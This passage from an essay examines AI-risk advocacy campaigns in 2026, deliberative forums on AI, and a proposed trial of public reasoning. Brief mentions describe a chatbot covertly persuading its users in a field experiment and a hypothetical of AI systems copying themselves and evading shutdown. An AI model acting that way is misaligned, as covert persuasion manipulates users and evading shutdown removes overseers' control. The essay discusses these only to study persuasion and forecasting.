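Organisers should expect a message to do less in public than it did in testing, because even in a well-designed survey experiment, researchers pay people for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly tried to persuade its users and had very little effect, probably in part because people rarely give a chatbot an opening to discuss politics in everyday use. The experiment didn't concern AI risk, but an advert that people can skip gets even less of their attention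 than a chatbot they have chosen to talk to.

### Campaigns on both sides in 2026

In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, launched a campaign called "donotaccept.ai", with a video for cinemas and outdoor adverts planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous. It shows that extinction would be terrible, which hardly anyone disputes. Another user thought the advert was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. Both could be right, since the video may well remind worried people to act but gives an undecided viewer no argument to weigh.

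ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, says on its home page (*Superintelligent AI*) that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This is a stronger claim than the best-known expert statement, from 2023, which called for action on AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A person can think two dangers both deserve attention without thinking they are equally large. Other groups talk less about extinction. The Future of Life Institute has a project called "Protect What's Human", and in September its head told Scripps News (*Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, 2026) that unchecked development could lead to machines running civilisation.

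On the other side, the Trump administration ran a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, as Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, and many of its members work on AI risk. Wilkins (2026) describes in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* how technology executives paid for adverts to improve public opinion of data centres.

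Some promotion was harder to recognise. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that companies or lobby groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't say that they were adverts. One disclosed advert named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic has ties to an advocacy group that campaigns on AI companies, so readers should check its evidence too. Still, undisclosed payment is a serious problem for anyone judging sources, because lateral reading can't reveal a sponsor that nobody has named.

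Not every AI company plays down the danger. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial in which Anthropic itself raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone. The ad may have been a sincere warning, an attempt to look more responsible than competitors, or both.

### Is one-sided advocacy justified if the danger is urgent?

Wilson believes that companies will build dangerous AI before researchers learn to make it safe, that competition stops companies from slowing down by themselves, and that only a mass movement can make governments step in. For anyone who accepts this, a balanced seminar is a strange response to an emergency. One-sided advocacy is also normal in politics, and people can hear the other side elsewhere. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public isn't paying attention, officials and lobbyists decide the policy, so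 staying neutral can amount to letting the better-funded side win.

However, the comparison with a fire assumes that there are signs of danger, which specialists dispute. Anyone who feels certain could use the same reasoning. An organisation that expects AI to cure major diseases could argue that millions of people will die for each year of delay, so there is no time to discuss the risks. If urgency excuses one-sided campaigning, both sides can use that excuse, and the public is left to compare their adverts.

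One-sided campaigns may lose the supporters they win when those supporters first meet a competent opponent. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, people who read arguments with objections attached lowered their estimates on balance.

Another objection is that slogans don't address the reason companies and governments keep racing. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that each fears its rivals will pull ahead if it slows down (2026). They propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments. But persuading governments to listen to such an assembly might take a campaign with slogans.

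An organisation that sincerely fears a catastrophe, or thinks the fear is doing harm, can reasonably campaign for what it believes, and a 30-second advert need not cover all the evidence. But urgency is a poor excuse for using arguments that the organisation's own experts consider weak, or for hiding who paid for the campaign. The organisation also should not treat the people it persuades as evidence that the public has weighed the arguments and agreed with it.

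### When people hear both sides

Deliberative polls are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to study a question. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then survey them again.

The largest community forum on AI with detailed results took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers its 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 people who only answered the surveys. The participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, each with arguments for and against, and answered five factual questions before and after the forum. The table gives results for two of these questions, including one about chatbot "hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact),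 and the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Knew what hallucinations are: before | After | Knew how chatbots work: before | After | Thought AI's impact positive: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 25.3% | 32.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 39.5% | 60.0% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 29.1% | 45.5% | 40.5% | 46.8% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
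| United States | 34.0% | 49.6% | 29.5% | 37.3% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants learned something, but after a weekend of study fewer than four in ten American participants could pick the correct description of how a chatbot works. The answers were all in the briefing, so the gains partly reflect memory. Only 39% of the people invited took part, and they were probably keener than those who didn't.

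Meta makes chatbots, so it may have welcomed the rise in favourable opinions of AI at a forum it helped to run, in countries it chose. But the briefings don't seem to have been purely promotional, because agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Participants could become more positive about AI and more aware of its flaws over the same weekend. The forum didn't test whether they had become better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

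Later forums have covered other practical questions. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports. The following month, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but less so if users had to approve each final action. Companies that sell agents helped organise this forum, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* explains, and whoever sets the agenda has a lot of influence. Asking people which safeguards would make them comfortable is different from asking whether anyone should build the system.

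Citizens' assemblies are smaller and take longer. The EPFL AI Center gathered 40 Swiss citizens for four days in November 2025. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They worked for more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. An awareness campaign could not give everyone in a country that much attention.

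Forums like these could still be useful for AI risk while the parties remain fairly close on it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research in which deliberation brought political opponents closer together on complicated policy questions, rather than symbolic ones tied to identity. If AI risk becomes a matter of party loyalty, the best time to hold these forums may have passed.

### What a campaign could do differently

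Adding the best counterargument is the change to a campaign with the most evidence behind it, although that evidence concerns persuasion. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that, outside advertising, answering an objection tends to make a message more persuasive, so organisers may lose nothing by doing it. An opponent should pick the objection so that organisers don't choose one that is easy to answer. A group that fears AI could ask Thorstad, and a group that doesn't could ask Carlsmith.

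Teaching a few concepts about AI also looks promising. The deliberative poll shows that ordinary people can learn such facts in a weekend, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that much shorter lessons can have some effect. In that study, randomly chosen participants received a general warning about AI before a chatbot tried to change their views. However, resisting a chatbot shows good judgment only if the chatbot is wrong. For arguments about AI risk, useful concepts would include how training rewards behaviour that developers can observe and why a system might behave differently during a test, and people on both sides should agree on which concepts are taught.

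Campaigners could easily tell people which near-term events would support each side. They could say, for example, that they will become more worried if testers find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown, and less worried if testers don't. The evidence for doing this is thin. In the adversarial collaboration, answers to even the best such questions would have changed skilled forecasters' views only a little, and that study didn't involve the public. The main benefit is that people could later check whether campaigners had updated their views as promised.

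Using messengers from several parties might keep AI risk from becoming a partisan issue. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, among many others. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Kahan's theory supports this approach, and the gaps between the parties are still small enough to make it worth trying. But a conservative who supports safeguards because a trusted conservative does may not have weighed any of the arguments. A broad coalition can keep people willing to listen, but campaigns still need to give them sound arguments.

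Repeating lessons seems sensible because the effects of prebunking fade within weeks, although there is only weak evidence that repetition helps. The effects of the East African school lessons lasted much longer, but those lessons took ten classes with a teacher. A campaign with a fixed budget may do more good by teaching fewer people properly than by showing everyone an advert once.

### A trial that would measure judgment

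Researchers could test much of this directly by randomly assigning adults to one of four groups. One group would get a few hours of reasoning training, such as argument mapping and practice with base rates. Another would learn how developers train and test AI systems. The third would get both courses, and the fourth would spend the same time on an unrelated subject, so that extra attention alone couldn't explain the results.

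Everyone would then read short arguments about AI risk and say whether each one supports its conclusion, regardless of whether they agree with it. The researchers could write two versions of each argument, one with a deliberate flaw, to avoid relying on graders who have their own views about AI. Some flaws would be logical and some technical.

| Type of flaw | In an argument for worry | In an argument for calm |
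|---|---|---|
| Logical | Power would help an AI system, so the system will try to take over the world | Past fears about technology were exaggerated, so this one must be too |
| Technical | A chatbot wrote a story about conquering humanity, so it must be planning to | A system passed a test for power-seeking, although the test gave it no way to gain power |

If general reasoning skills carry over to AI risk, training in them should help people catch logical flaws in the arguments. If McPeck is right that these skills don't carry over, the training should do little, and people who learned about AI should do better. Kahan's theory predicts that people in every group will mostly catch flaws in arguments they already dislike. Researchers could check this by recording everyone's views and politics at the start of the study.

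The researchers would calculate discernment (d′) separately for each side of the debate, using the shares of sound and flawed arguments that people accept. These invented results show why they would need to measure both sides.

| Group | Worry: sound accepted | Worry: flawed accepted | d′ | Calm: sound accepted | Calm: flawed accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lessons | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 70% | 50% | 0.52 |
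| A course that improves judgment | 75% | 40% | 0.93 | 75% | 40% | 0.93 |
| A course that only takes sides | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 80% | 63% | 0.51 |

A poll about worry might show no change after a course that improves people's judgment and a large change after one that argues for one side. An organisation that wanted to calm people down would then wrongly choose the one-sided course.

A retest after six months should use new arguments. Some should appear in what looks like an unrelated survey about the news, like the telephone survey Nisbett's team used, so that the test doesn't prompt people to use their training. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin followed people for a year after a deliberation, so a six-month wait is practical.

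The researchers would need about 780 people at the retest to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations from either course. They would need about four times as many, or 3,100, to find out whether each course works better when combined with the other. If 27% drop out, as in the East African secondary school trials, they would need to start with about 4,300. Paying that many people $15 an hour for four hours would cost $258,000, not counting teachers and materials. That is less than 2% of what Public First Action set aside for its conservative project alone.
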